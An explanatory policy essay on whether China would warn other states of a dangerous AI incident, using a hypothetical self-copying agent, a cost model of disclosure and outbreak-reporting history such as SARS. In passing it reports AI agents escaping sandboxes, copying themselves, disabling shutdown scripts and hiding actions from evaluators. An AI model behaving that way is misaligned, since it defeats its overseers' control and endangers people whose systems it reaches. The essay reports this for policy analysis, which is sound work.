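# Would China Tell Other States About a Dangerous AI Incident?

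## What disclosure means and who in China would decide

China and the United States lead the world in developing advanced AI, and an accident with such a system could spread beyond the country where it began. Suppose a Chinese company is using an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web or writing and running code. The agent finds a gap in the company's network controls and copies itself to rented servers in Germany, Brazil and Singapore. Engineers notice the traffic the next morning and call the regulators. For some hours, China's government is the only one that knows. A warning in that time could let the three countries find the copies and switch off the servers. Nobody can say for certain whether China's leaders would send one, but their decision would depend partly on what they themselves would gain or lose by it.

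### Two kinds of incident

The runaway agent is a case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. "Promptly" is the vague part of that definition. *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡, 2026), an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a borderline case at the US company OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training had to find the author of a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing, and Google and Bing blocked it. It then found a hole in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to isolate a system under test, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised their highest alarm within 12 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the training job only after two and a half hours. Whether that counts as prompt depends on what the agent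 could have done in the meantime.

Some writers reserve "loss of control" for much worse events. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an AI that evades its creators, gathers resources, replicates itself and amasses power. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control, which it calls deviation, bounded and strict. The wider meaning works better for a question about early warning, because a minor incident and a catastrophe may look alike in the first hours.

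According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese officials left open the possibility in a 2024 safety framework that future AI would obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes behaviour that the industry has already reported: models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their actions from evaluators, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems.

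A dangerous-capability event is the discovery that a model can do something gravely harmful, such as break into hardened networks, whether or not it has escaped or caused harm. Zhang and colleagues report that in November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, published tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It rated two of them high risk. One worry was how often untrained people could get complete attack code from them. Such a finding matters most for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall it.

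The case for telling other countries is stronger for the runaway agent than for the laboratory finding. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Under their scheme, a developer's loss of control triggers escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. They defend such early triggers where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see both the danger and the damage. The hypothetical closely fits the last condition, because the Chinese company knows what got out, but only the people running servers in Germany or Brazil can see what the copies are doing there. For a danger found in internal testing, Gomez and colleagues think the question of escalation arises once someone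 observes it in real use.

### Four acts of disclosure

News of an incident can move in four ways:

- A company tells Beijing.
- A company publishes an account.
- Beijing tells another government or an international body, perhaps in private. This is notification.
- Beijing speaks publicly.

Public disclosure is an account that anyone can read, whether it comes from a company, a researcher or a state. Any of the four kinds of disclosure can happen without the others, so calling them all "transparency" is confusing.

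In September, for example, OpenAI published its own report on the escape. It also confirmed incidents, traced by the research company Transluce, that had involved US government websites over the summer, and said it had told dozens of governments, universities and other bodies that its models' activity might have affected their sites. By 胡's account, all of this disclosure came from a company or from outside researchers, so it is no evidence of how Washington would treat Beijing in an emergency. A frank report from a Chinese company would be equally weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

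Companies can also know things they do not publish. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without releasing the results. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Outsiders cannot tell whether regulators saw the unpublished results. Chinese rules already require companies to report some incidents to the authorities, but a company can only report what it has noticed. In *从失控入侵到擅自行动，人工智能为何频频“闯祸”？*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV (王, 张 and 唐, 2026), the CAICT engineer Cheng Ying explains that agents act through long chains of decisions, so people often find abnormal behaviour only when they trace events afterwards, which leaves regulators very little time to respond.

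The Chinese government can warn the public about an AI system without addressing any other state. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned users in China that it might misunderstand them and delete their emails or core production data.

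Notification matters most for the runaway agent. A private message can include the server addresses, the stolen passwords and the flaw the agent used, which would help attackers if published. A government can send it before the facts are settled. Notification is also a better test of the leadership's willingness to tell other states than a public statement is, because leaders can warn another government without admitting anything to their own citizens. The incident channel, which the US and China agreed on in September 2026 for warnings about serious AI incidents, is for such messages.

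The drawback of private messages is that they leave little trace. A failure to warn tends to become public later, along with the damage, but a successful private warning may never become public. The lack of a public record is therefore weak evidence that Beijing said nothing, and the public record as a whole probably makes governments look somewhat worse at warning others than they are.

### What counts as self-interest

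Regime self-interest covers the Communist Party's hold on power, order at home, China's economic and military strength, and its standing abroad, all as the leadership sees them. It does not include the interests of lower officials. A provincial official or a chief executive might hide an accident from Beijing to save a career, and the leadership could not then decide whether to disclose it because it would not know about it.

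A single official text can express all of these interests. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI in a magazine that the internet regulator publishes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen accused hostile forces of using generative AI to spread political rumours and stir up conflict, and called this a threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Chen's article also describes AI as a strategic battleground among major powers and urges China to push ahead with it. The Straits Times reports that he named two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. So the minister responsible for protecting the regime wants AI to be both restrained and developed further.

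The balance between those two wishes shifts. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and favours growth when it feels behind. Between 2020 and 2022, when it was confident in Chinese AI, it cracked down on the technology sector and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Then ChatGPT appeared as the economy was faltering. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, but companies and scholars objected, and the final version in July was softer. Because self-interest changed direction so quickly in domestic rules, it would be rash to assume that it always favours secrecy, or always favours openness, towards other states. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) treats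 Xi Jinping's interest in keeping order as an opening for cooperation on AI risk, though a narrowing one.

Concern for foreigners is a different motive from self-interest. A leader might warn Germany because Germans might get hurt, or because Berlin would otherwise ban Chinese models, and the message might be word for word the same. Legal duty is a third motive. The International Health Regulations, for instance, require states to notify the World Health Organization of outbreaks that may cross borders. A purely self-interested government would follow such a rule only to avoid the consequences of being caught breaking it. Observers cannot tell a government's motive from the message alone, but they can look at when it discloses and whether it does so even when disclosure would hurt its own interests.

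### The bodies that would handle an incident

Who would approve a warning to a foreign government is a matter of inference from what the various bodies do already. The fullest map in English is Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis that its China centre wrote ahead of planned US-China talks on AI. Its main finding is that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models and holds authority across the fields they touch. (Its authors find much the same gap in Washington, so a Chinese official with a warning to give might also struggle to find the right American to give it to.)

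News of an incident would probably reach the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) early. The CAC regulates online content, data security and algorithms. Developers of public generative AI services must file with it, and 王 and colleagues report that 1,112 services had done so by the end of August 2026. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC also guided the standards committee that wrote the 2026 safety framework. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, so the first official to hear about an escaped agent may also be responsible for managing what the public hears.

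Two ministries would want to influence the decision. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, which it used to caution users about OpenClaw. It can call on engineers, but it also has an industry to promote. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and threats to the state. Given its minister's views, it would probably ask whether a foreign power had caused the incident or could exploit it, and what a warning would reveal. The police ministry has its own cybersecurity bureau, and the armed forces send assessments of new technology up a separate reporting chain.

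It is less clear how well any of these bodies could assess an AI incident. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a state-led benchmark for testing models. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Those are real faults, but very different from an AI agent operating out of control in another country.

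The foreign ministry would most likely deliver the message, but others would decide whether to send it. The ministry speaks for China in international AI talks, and its department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. But Asia Society points out that it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the CAC, MIIT or the military, and that it relies on outside experts to understand the models.

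The decision would probably fall to Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, because only they sit above all of these organisations. Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff, belongs to that committee and holds a post in the Party commission over the CAC, so Asia Society expects the regulator's threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly. Another member, Ding Xuexiang, oversees technology and economic planning. Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several people and kept any one of them from taking sole charge. In a crisis, Xi might decide quickly himself, or the others might argue at length before the matter reaches him.

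China's leadership has at least told the government to prepare for AI incidents. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April Xi called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI, and in September TC260 issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues propose measures for each of China's four phases of emergency response. Under their proposals developers would report to the authorities or the public, but the proposals don't include notifying foreign governments.

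### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Foreign scientists looking for a Chinese counterpart usually meet the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its organisers present it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up inside government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it is a looser network of existing universities and institutes, with a phone number and address at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It represents China abroad and advises the government. Its well-connected leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

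CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact tie to the state. They suspect that the government backs it mainly to have a seat in international discussions. CnAISDA is not a regulator, and none of its prominent experts can negotiate for China. If a Tsinghua professor called a colleague in London about the runaway agent, the call might be very useful, but it would not be notification, and the British government would have to guess whether Beijing endorsed it.

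One view is that Chinese leaders who cared only about staying in power would warn other states quickly, because a system that nobody controls endangers them as well. A rival view is that the same leaders would keep quiet for as long as they could, because admitting the incident would weaken their authority at home and their advantage abroad.

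## The case for warning and the case for silence

### Reasons to warn

An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese company starts out inside China. It could damage a bank or a power grid there before it reaches a server abroad, or fill Chinese social media with political material that censors cannot trace to any person. Even leaders who care only about staying in power would want to stop it. Thorbecke makes a version of this argument, hoping that Xi's interest in order leaves room for cooperation.

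Chinese scientists and standards bodies have described such dangers for years. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. The network-security specialist Fang Binxing wrote in 2020 about systems that might harm people in order to survive. In 2024 the standards body TC260 told companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection doesn't show how many officials share the worry. The TC260 passages they quote are much more exact about forbidden speech, requiring a service to suspend a user who enters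 illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

But a government that fears a system can try to contain it without telling anyone. If the copies in Germany, Brazil and Singapore never harm China, the party may be fairly safe while people elsewhere suffer. Self-protection gives China a reason to warn other states only when the escaped system still threatens China and China cannot stop it alone.

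China might well need help with an agent on rented servers abroad, because only German police can seize a machine in Frankfurt. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, uses an American accident to argue for cooperation. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it. But anyone could already download that model, so Washington didn't have to tell Beijing anything to get the help. A Chinese company could also avoid disclosing an incident by reporting server abuse to the German firm that rents out the machine, without mentioning AI. The firm might act within the hour, or it might leave the report in a queue over the weekend. A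 government's warning would be more likely to get a prompt response.

A warning could also stop a foreign government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao argues that when states distrust each other, they may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a hostile operation, and may retaliate. This is a serious argument for a purely self-interested regime, since American retaliation could do China far more damage than the agent would. But a government that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident, so a denial alone would do little to convince the victim. A message containing the agent's server addresses and the passwords it stole would be more convincing, because an attacker who sent those would wreck its own operation. Speaking first is also risky, because a victim who does not know where an intrusion came from cannot retaliate against China,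 and the warning would reveal the source. The argument for warning is therefore strongest when the traffic already points to China.

Concealment may also hurt China. Foreign governments that discovered a hidden incident would object to both the accident and the silence, and they would believe Chinese assurances less the next time. It is less certain that they would punish the silence. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, assume that nobody imposes sanctions on a country after a full epidemic, partly because it would look cruel to punish a country that has just lost so many people. China could not count on such sympathy if most of the damage were in Germany. It might therefore be punished more heavily for hiding an escaped AI agent than for hiding a disease, which usually kills the concealing country's own citizens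 first.

China's wish to lead on AI governance is another reason to warn other states. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, conducted soon after ChatGPT's release, the security researcher Bill Drexel says that China badly wants other countries to see it as a leader in AI, including in regulation. China has since put more effort into this, launching a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and, according to Asia Times (2026), forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference there in July. A partner whose hospitals lost their records to a Chinese AI agent while Beijing kept quiet would have reason to reconsider the partnership. But China can gain most of this prestige by hosting conferences and writing frameworks, without admitting to any accidents. Drexel's co-author Hannah Kelley asks whether its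 support for standards is all for show. This is probably the weakest argument for warning, because China loses no prestige if the incident stays secret.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Drexel and Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, believe the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. They blame a loose safety culture, a long record of mismanaged crises and what Kelley calls "state-induced disaster amnesia", which spares the state a public backlash. Kelley thinks Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to avoid them.

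China's leaders have reason to fear blame. The party takes credit for the country's progress in AI, so it can expect people to ask who let an agent escape. Foreign governments might also ban Chinese models or demand compensation. But the Chinese public need not learn of a private warning to Berlin, and if the news did get out, the leadership could blame the company and punish its managers. The main risk is that Berlin would not keep the secret, especially if German ministers had to explain a blackout to their own voters.

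Officials may also keep secrets out of habit, without weighing the consequences. Kelley points out that the authorities harassed, detained or discredited people who raised the alarm about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 in Wuhan. Research on outbreaks gives the idea some support. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, a 2013 study, found that the time between reports on ProMED-mail, an informal disease-alert service, and reports from the World Health Organization (WHO) varied with a country's civil liberties and level of human development. The study could not account for differences in communications technology, so it may exaggerate the effect of openness.

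The same study found that the gap narrowed after states adopted the revised International Health Regulations in 2005, so habits can change. States with other political systems can also hide outbreaks. PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats* describes how Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia consistently played down Ebola in 2014. Kelley's examples also concern citizens who spoke out in public, and a government that silences a doctor may still report the disease to the WHO. Her remark that few people in China warned about AI is out of date, since Xiao reports that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai now discuss safety evaluation openly. But discussing risks in general is much easier than admitting to a recent accident.

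A warning could also show a rival how advanced Chinese AI is. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American companies were debating. If Washington shares that doubt, news of a Chinese agent that broke out and copied itself would be valuable intelligence. Xiao writes that when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close Chinese models had come. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, floated sanctions. A warning could also embarrass China by exposing a weakness. If the agent got out through a badly configured sandbox and nobody noticed until morning, foreign experts would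 conclude that Chinese companies were behind in controlling their systems.

Beijing could keep much of this to itself. The recipient needs to know where the copies are and how they got in, but not how engineers trained the model. China's leading companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can test, so the abilities of those models are hardly secret. A warning about a military system, or a model still inside a laboratory, might reveal something new, and the leadership would have the strongest reason to say nothing in those cases.

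Many Chinese commentators think Washington would exploit whatever it learned. Asia Times quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who says the US is using AI talks to write global rules that would permanently hold other nations back. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke. A leader who thought this way would expect Washington to use a Chinese accident as the excuse for the next round of chip controls.

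But Washington has never waited for an accident. It stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019, banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips in October 2022 and extended the limits on machines a year later. Only the sanctions that a warning would *add* to these should count against warning. Asia Times also finds a consensus in China that further curbs will merely push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the leaders believe that, another round should not frighten them much. (They may not believe it. Governments under sanctions often say that the sanctions are doing them good.)

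The most extreme fear is of a preventive attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, proposed considering strikes on Chinese data centres if China made a surprise breakthrough. The strikes would come before China reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, traces the broader theory behind such ideas to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field. They therefore predict cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, on the rival's data centres.

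An ordinary escaped agent gives nobody a reason to bomb a data centre, and Stokes is an analyst whose proposal is not American policy. But a warning about an extraordinary agent might be Washington's first evidence of a breakthrough. Silence is also risky, because a runaway project that American intelligence discovered for itself would look even more like a secret bid for dominance. The possibility of an attack could still affect a Chinese leader's decision about whether to warn, even if the leader thought an attack unlikely.

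### A simple model of the choice

Five quantities are enough to put these arguments together:

- H is the harm the incident does to the regime.
- r is the share of that harm that a warning would avert.
- C is the cost to the regime of other governments knowing, including blame, sanctions and lost secrets.
- p is the chance that they find out anyway.
- L is the extra penalty if they find out that China hid the incident.

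Leaders who stay silent bear all of H, and they run a risk p of also having to bear C and L. Leaders who warn bear what remains of H, and they bear C for certain:

cost of silence = H + p(C + L)

cost of warning = (1 − r)H + C

So warning is cheaper when

rH + pL > (1 − p)C

The left side shows the two benefits of warning, which averts harm and removes the risk of a penalty for concealment. The right side shows the part of C that silence could be expected to save. A danger to the party raises H, useful foreign help raises r, and the risk that others mistake a hidden accident for an attack raises L. Blame, exposure and fear of sanctions raise C.

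Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are illustrative. They are in arbitrary units of harm to the regime, with r = 0.3, C = 40 and L = 20 throughout.

| Incident | H | p | rH + pL | (1 − p)C | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, hard to trace | 100 | 0.2 | 34 | 32 | Warn, but only just |
| Contained, hard to trace | 5 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 32 | Stay silent |
| Contained, easy to trace | 5 | 0.9 | 19.5 | 4 | Warn |

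The severe incident does twenty times as much harm as the contained one, yet the leaders favour warning by only two points. If a warning would avert 25 per cent of the harm instead of 30, the left side falls to 29 and they stay silent. They would also stay silent if they saw a 1 per cent chance that a warning would lead to an attack and a loss of 1,000, because that adds 10 to C and raises the right side to 40.

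For the contained incident, the case for warning depends almost entirely on whether others will find out. With these numbers, warning is the better choice once p passes about 64 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for the severe incident. Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for better detection. If foreign governments doubled the penalty, L, to 40 but still had only a 20 per cent chance of discovering the contained incident, the left side would rise to 9.5, far short of 32.

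H measures only harm to the regime. If an agent wrecked hospitals in Brazil but left China alone, the leadership might therefore see the incident as "contained", with an H of 5. Brazil's suffering would matter to such a government only through C and L, and if the agent were hard to trace, L would have to exceed about 150 before a warning was worthwhile. This is the model's most disturbing result, because a country that badly needs a warning may be one whose losses hardly affect the decision to give it.

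C can also vary, and would probably be lower for a message that stays private than for a public one. At p = 0.2, though, C would have to fall from 40 to below 7 for a warning about the contained incident to be worthwhile.

### Waiting, and leaders who are not told

In the model, the leaders know what has happened and choose once. In practice, they would know very little on the first morning. If they think the incident is equally likely to be severe or contained, the average H is 52.5, the left side is about 20, and they stay silent. They would warn only if they were at least about 93 per cent sure that it was severe.

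The leaders therefore have a reason to wait a day for better information, but the agent goes on copying itself, and a warning achieves less as time passes. If r falls from 0.3 to 0.2 in that day and the leaders learn that the incident is severe, the left side is 24 against 32, so they still stay silent, now because a warning would achieve too little. A rise in p could still change their minds, for example if a German company found strange traffic and started asking questions. A government that reasoned like this would tend to warn late, shortly before others found out for themselves.

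Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* explains that plans to contain a deadly flu depend on someone recognising human-to-human spread within about three weeks of the first case. The equivalent window for a self-copying AI agent might be only hours. If a government accepted the early trigger that Gomez and colleagues propose for a loss of control, it would no longer have an excuse to wait.

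The leaders may also never get to choose, because an engineer or a provincial official may decide not to report the incident to them. That person also weighs H against C, but for their own career. Kelley observes that Chinese whistleblowers have almost no protection and seldom manage to raise public awareness, so they risk a great deal for very little. Similar obstacles exist elsewhere. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a 2026 study, field epidemiologists described political, behavioural and bureaucratic barriers to reporting below the national level, as well as shortages of staff and laboratories. For AI, Xiao adds an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced systems but governments have the power to act.

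Foreign governments can easily mistake a failure of internal reporting for a policy of secrecy. If 60 per cent of serious incidents reached China's leaders in time, and the leaders warned other states about half of those, foreign governments would hear of only 30 per cent. They might take the silence about the other 70 per cent as deliberate, although in most of those cases the leaders would have made no decision because the news had not reached them in time.

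### What research on disease outbreaks adds

Governments face a similar choice when they discover an outbreak. Peru reported cholera in 1991, and its neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan put the lost food sales and tourism (C) at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health and productivity (H).

Their 2007 paper models the decision as a game between a country, its trading partners and the WHO. The country first decides how much to spend on looking for disease. If it finds an outbreak, it can report it or keep quiet. A report brings medical help from the WHO, which makes a full epidemic less likely, and trade sanctions from partners who want to keep the disease out. In the basic version the country reports when

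S ≤ [p₁(0) − p₁(c)] × y

Here S is the cost of the sanctions, p₁(0) is the chance of an epidemic without help, p₁(c) is the chance with an amount of help c, and y is the loss of life an epidemic would cause at home. The right side is the harm that help averts, so it corresponds to rH above, and S corresponds to C. This is the earlier rule with p at zero, which describes a country that nobody could catch. The formula leaves out deaths abroad because the reporting government does not count them. The WHO does count them, but it cannot bargain for a report by threatening to withhold help, because it would want to help anyway once it knew of an outbreak.

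*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that states hide disease outbreaks because their trading partners cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once they know. The same problem would apply to chip export controls. An American president could promise never to use a Chinese warning as grounds for new controls, but Congress or the next president could ignore the promise, and Beijing would know that.

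Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, developed the model into a signalling game, in which the country has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and others draw conclusions from what it reports. Each of their three results has a parallel in AI.

Some sanctions encourage reporting. If partners already restrict trade because they fear an undetected disease outbreak, a country loses less by reporting one. American chip controls may work a little like this, since China has already lost access to the best chips and can't lose it again by warning other states. The comparison is imperfect, because Washington imposed those controls to slow a rival and would keep them no matter how safe Chinese AI became.

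Better tests can discourage reporting, because partners find a positive report more alarming when the test is more reliable, and they react more harshly. In the 2007 version, partners also relax when no report comes, which makes silence even more attractive, and the country may spend less on looking. China's planned state benchmark for AI models could have a similar side effect. If it became good enough for foreign governments to trust, a finding that a model could break into hardened networks would be more damaging to share.

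The third result concerns news from unofficial sources. In 2007 Malani and Laxminarayan thought that more accurate rumours might discourage reporting, much as better tests do. By 2011 they were more optimistic, calling informal surveillance an important way for outbreaks to become known and less likely to discourage disclosure. The 2014 study *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* fits the later view, though an association cannot prove that journalists cause faster reports. China's press is not free, but if an agent escaped, much of the evidence would be in foreign server logs. For incidents that cross borders, p might therefore be higher than China's control of its media suggests.

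Real governments might not behave as these models predict. The best evidence that they do comes from Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports of meningitis to the WHO from 54 countries. Two policy changes had altered the consequences of reporting. After an outbreak during the Hajj in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford, and countries that sent pilgrims had reason to fear that a report would make their citizens a target. In 1996, an international programme began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic, so reporting brought a reward.

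Compared with the earlier trend, an additional 5 per cent of countries stopped reporting cases each year under the Saudi rule, and about 6 per cent more reported each year once the vaccine programme began. Measles reports, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the rise remained clear but the fall became smaller and statistically weaker. So the evidence that rewards encourage reporting is stronger than the evidence that costs suppress it.

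Reporting fell mostly in countries that could plausibly claim to have no cases. Twenty-one of the 54 countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are so common that nobody would have believed such a claim. Reporting there fell much less than elsewhere. The model captures this effect through p.

Laxminarayan and colleagues acknowledge that their study has weaknesses. It was observational, so other changes at the same time could have affected the result. For example, the WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine programme, and that alone might have raised the numbers. The researchers doubt that it explains the whole rise, because better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

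*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) covers more diseases, using data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to try to separate governments that could not report promptly from those that did not want to. Both inability and unwillingness caused delays. Worsnop concludes that better surveillance may not be enough unless someone also reduces the economic and political harm that states suffer when they report.

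Unlike most of the countries in this research, China is rich, has its own engineers, and would rarely need anything as basic as a vaccine. To deal with an escaped agent, it would mainly need legal and physical help, such as someone in Frankfurt with the authority to switch off a server. That help might be very valuable. But the vaccine programme guaranteed doses, whereas no organisation today guarantees help to a government that reports an AI incident. Chinese leaders would have to warn other states without knowing whether help would arrive before sanctions.

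## SARS, H7N9 bird flu and COVID-19: three outbreaks, three records of notification

Since 2002, three new and dangerous respiratory diseases have first been detected in China: SARS, H7N9 bird flu and COVID-19. The Chinese government hid much of the SARS outbreak from WHO and other governments but reported H7N9 promptly. It reported some facts about COVID-19 quickly and others late or not at all. The Communist Party ruled throughout, so a general habit of secrecy cannot explain the differences.

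### What the International Health Regulations require

When SARS broke out, China had no treaty obligation to report it, because the International Health Regulations (IHR) then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had been redrafting the regulations for about a decade, and SARS led them to finish sooner, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which examined the response to COVID-19. Governments agreed on the new version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007.

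The new rules can apply to any disease. Once a national government learns of an urgent health event, it has 48 hours to assess it. If the event might become an international emergency, the government then has 24 hours to notify WHO. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the commission's main report, lists four conditions, of which an event must meet at least two:

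- It has a serious impact on public health.
- It is unusual or unexpected.
- It carries a significant risk of spreading abroad.
- It carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

SARS, polio, smallpox and any new subtype of influenza qualify automatically. The last of the four conditions makes the risk of restrictions a reason to report an outbreak, even though fear of restrictions is a common reason for hiding one.

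The 24 hours start only when the government has finished its assessment, so a government can delay notification by prolonging the assessment. To guard against this, the rules let WHO act on news from other sources. It can ask a government to verify a rumour, and the government must answer within 24 hours. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress, therefore distinguishes verification, in which a state responds to a request, from notification, in which it reports an event without being asked.

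WHO cannot force a country to report. Countries face no penalty for failing to do so, as Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies?* points out, and WHO cannot investigate inside a country without its cooperation. The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), and left the 24-hour reporting duty in place.

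### SARS: three months of silence and a sudden reversal

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, in mid-November 2002. By late January, provincial health officials had written a report on the disease and classified it as top secret. On 10 February 2003, a reader of ProMED, an informal disease-alert service, asked whether anyone knew about deaths in Guangzhou, and WHO asked the Chinese government about them. The next day, 87 days after the first known case, China reported 305 cases and five deaths. It soon said the outbreak was under control.

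China then told WHO very little for six weeks. On 21 February, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Part of the problem was that Chinese scientists did not yet know the cause of the disease. Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press (AP) investigations, notes that some at first mistakenly blamed chlamydia. But Beijing also withheld the number of patients, which it could count without knowing the cause.

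In early April, the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told journalists that Beijing had 12 cases and that China was safe to visit. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of 60 cases in one military hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which did not use his letter, and then *Time* magazine published his account. *Time* also reported that hospitals had put SARS patients into ambulances and a hotel to hide them from visiting WHO experts. On 16 April, the WHO team said publicly that Beijing might have as many as 200 cases, when the official figure was 37.

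Four days later, the government announced 339 confirmed cases in the city. It dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and cancelled the week-long May holiday. Officials blamed part of the gap on the capital's many military hospitals, which did not report to the city's health authorities.

By then, candour had become the safer course for several reasons. The cover-up had already been exposed, so further denial would have made the leaders look foolish. The disease was in the capital, and holidaymakers and migrant workers were about to carry it to provinces with much weaker hospitals. The leadership could not stop that without honest figures from officials across the country, and it was unlikely to get them while Beijing's own numbers were false. WHO had also advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong since 2 April, so hiding the outbreak no longer protected China from restrictions.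 Hu Jintao, who had led the party for only five months, could blame the cover-up on a minister and a mayor.

All of this happened within about three weeks, and nobody can say which pressure mattered most, but both times others spoke before the leadership did. China sent its first report in February the day after an outsider asked about the deaths, and it corrected the Beijing figures only after a surgeon and a WHO team had contradicted them. SARS infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774, according to the Congressional Research Service.

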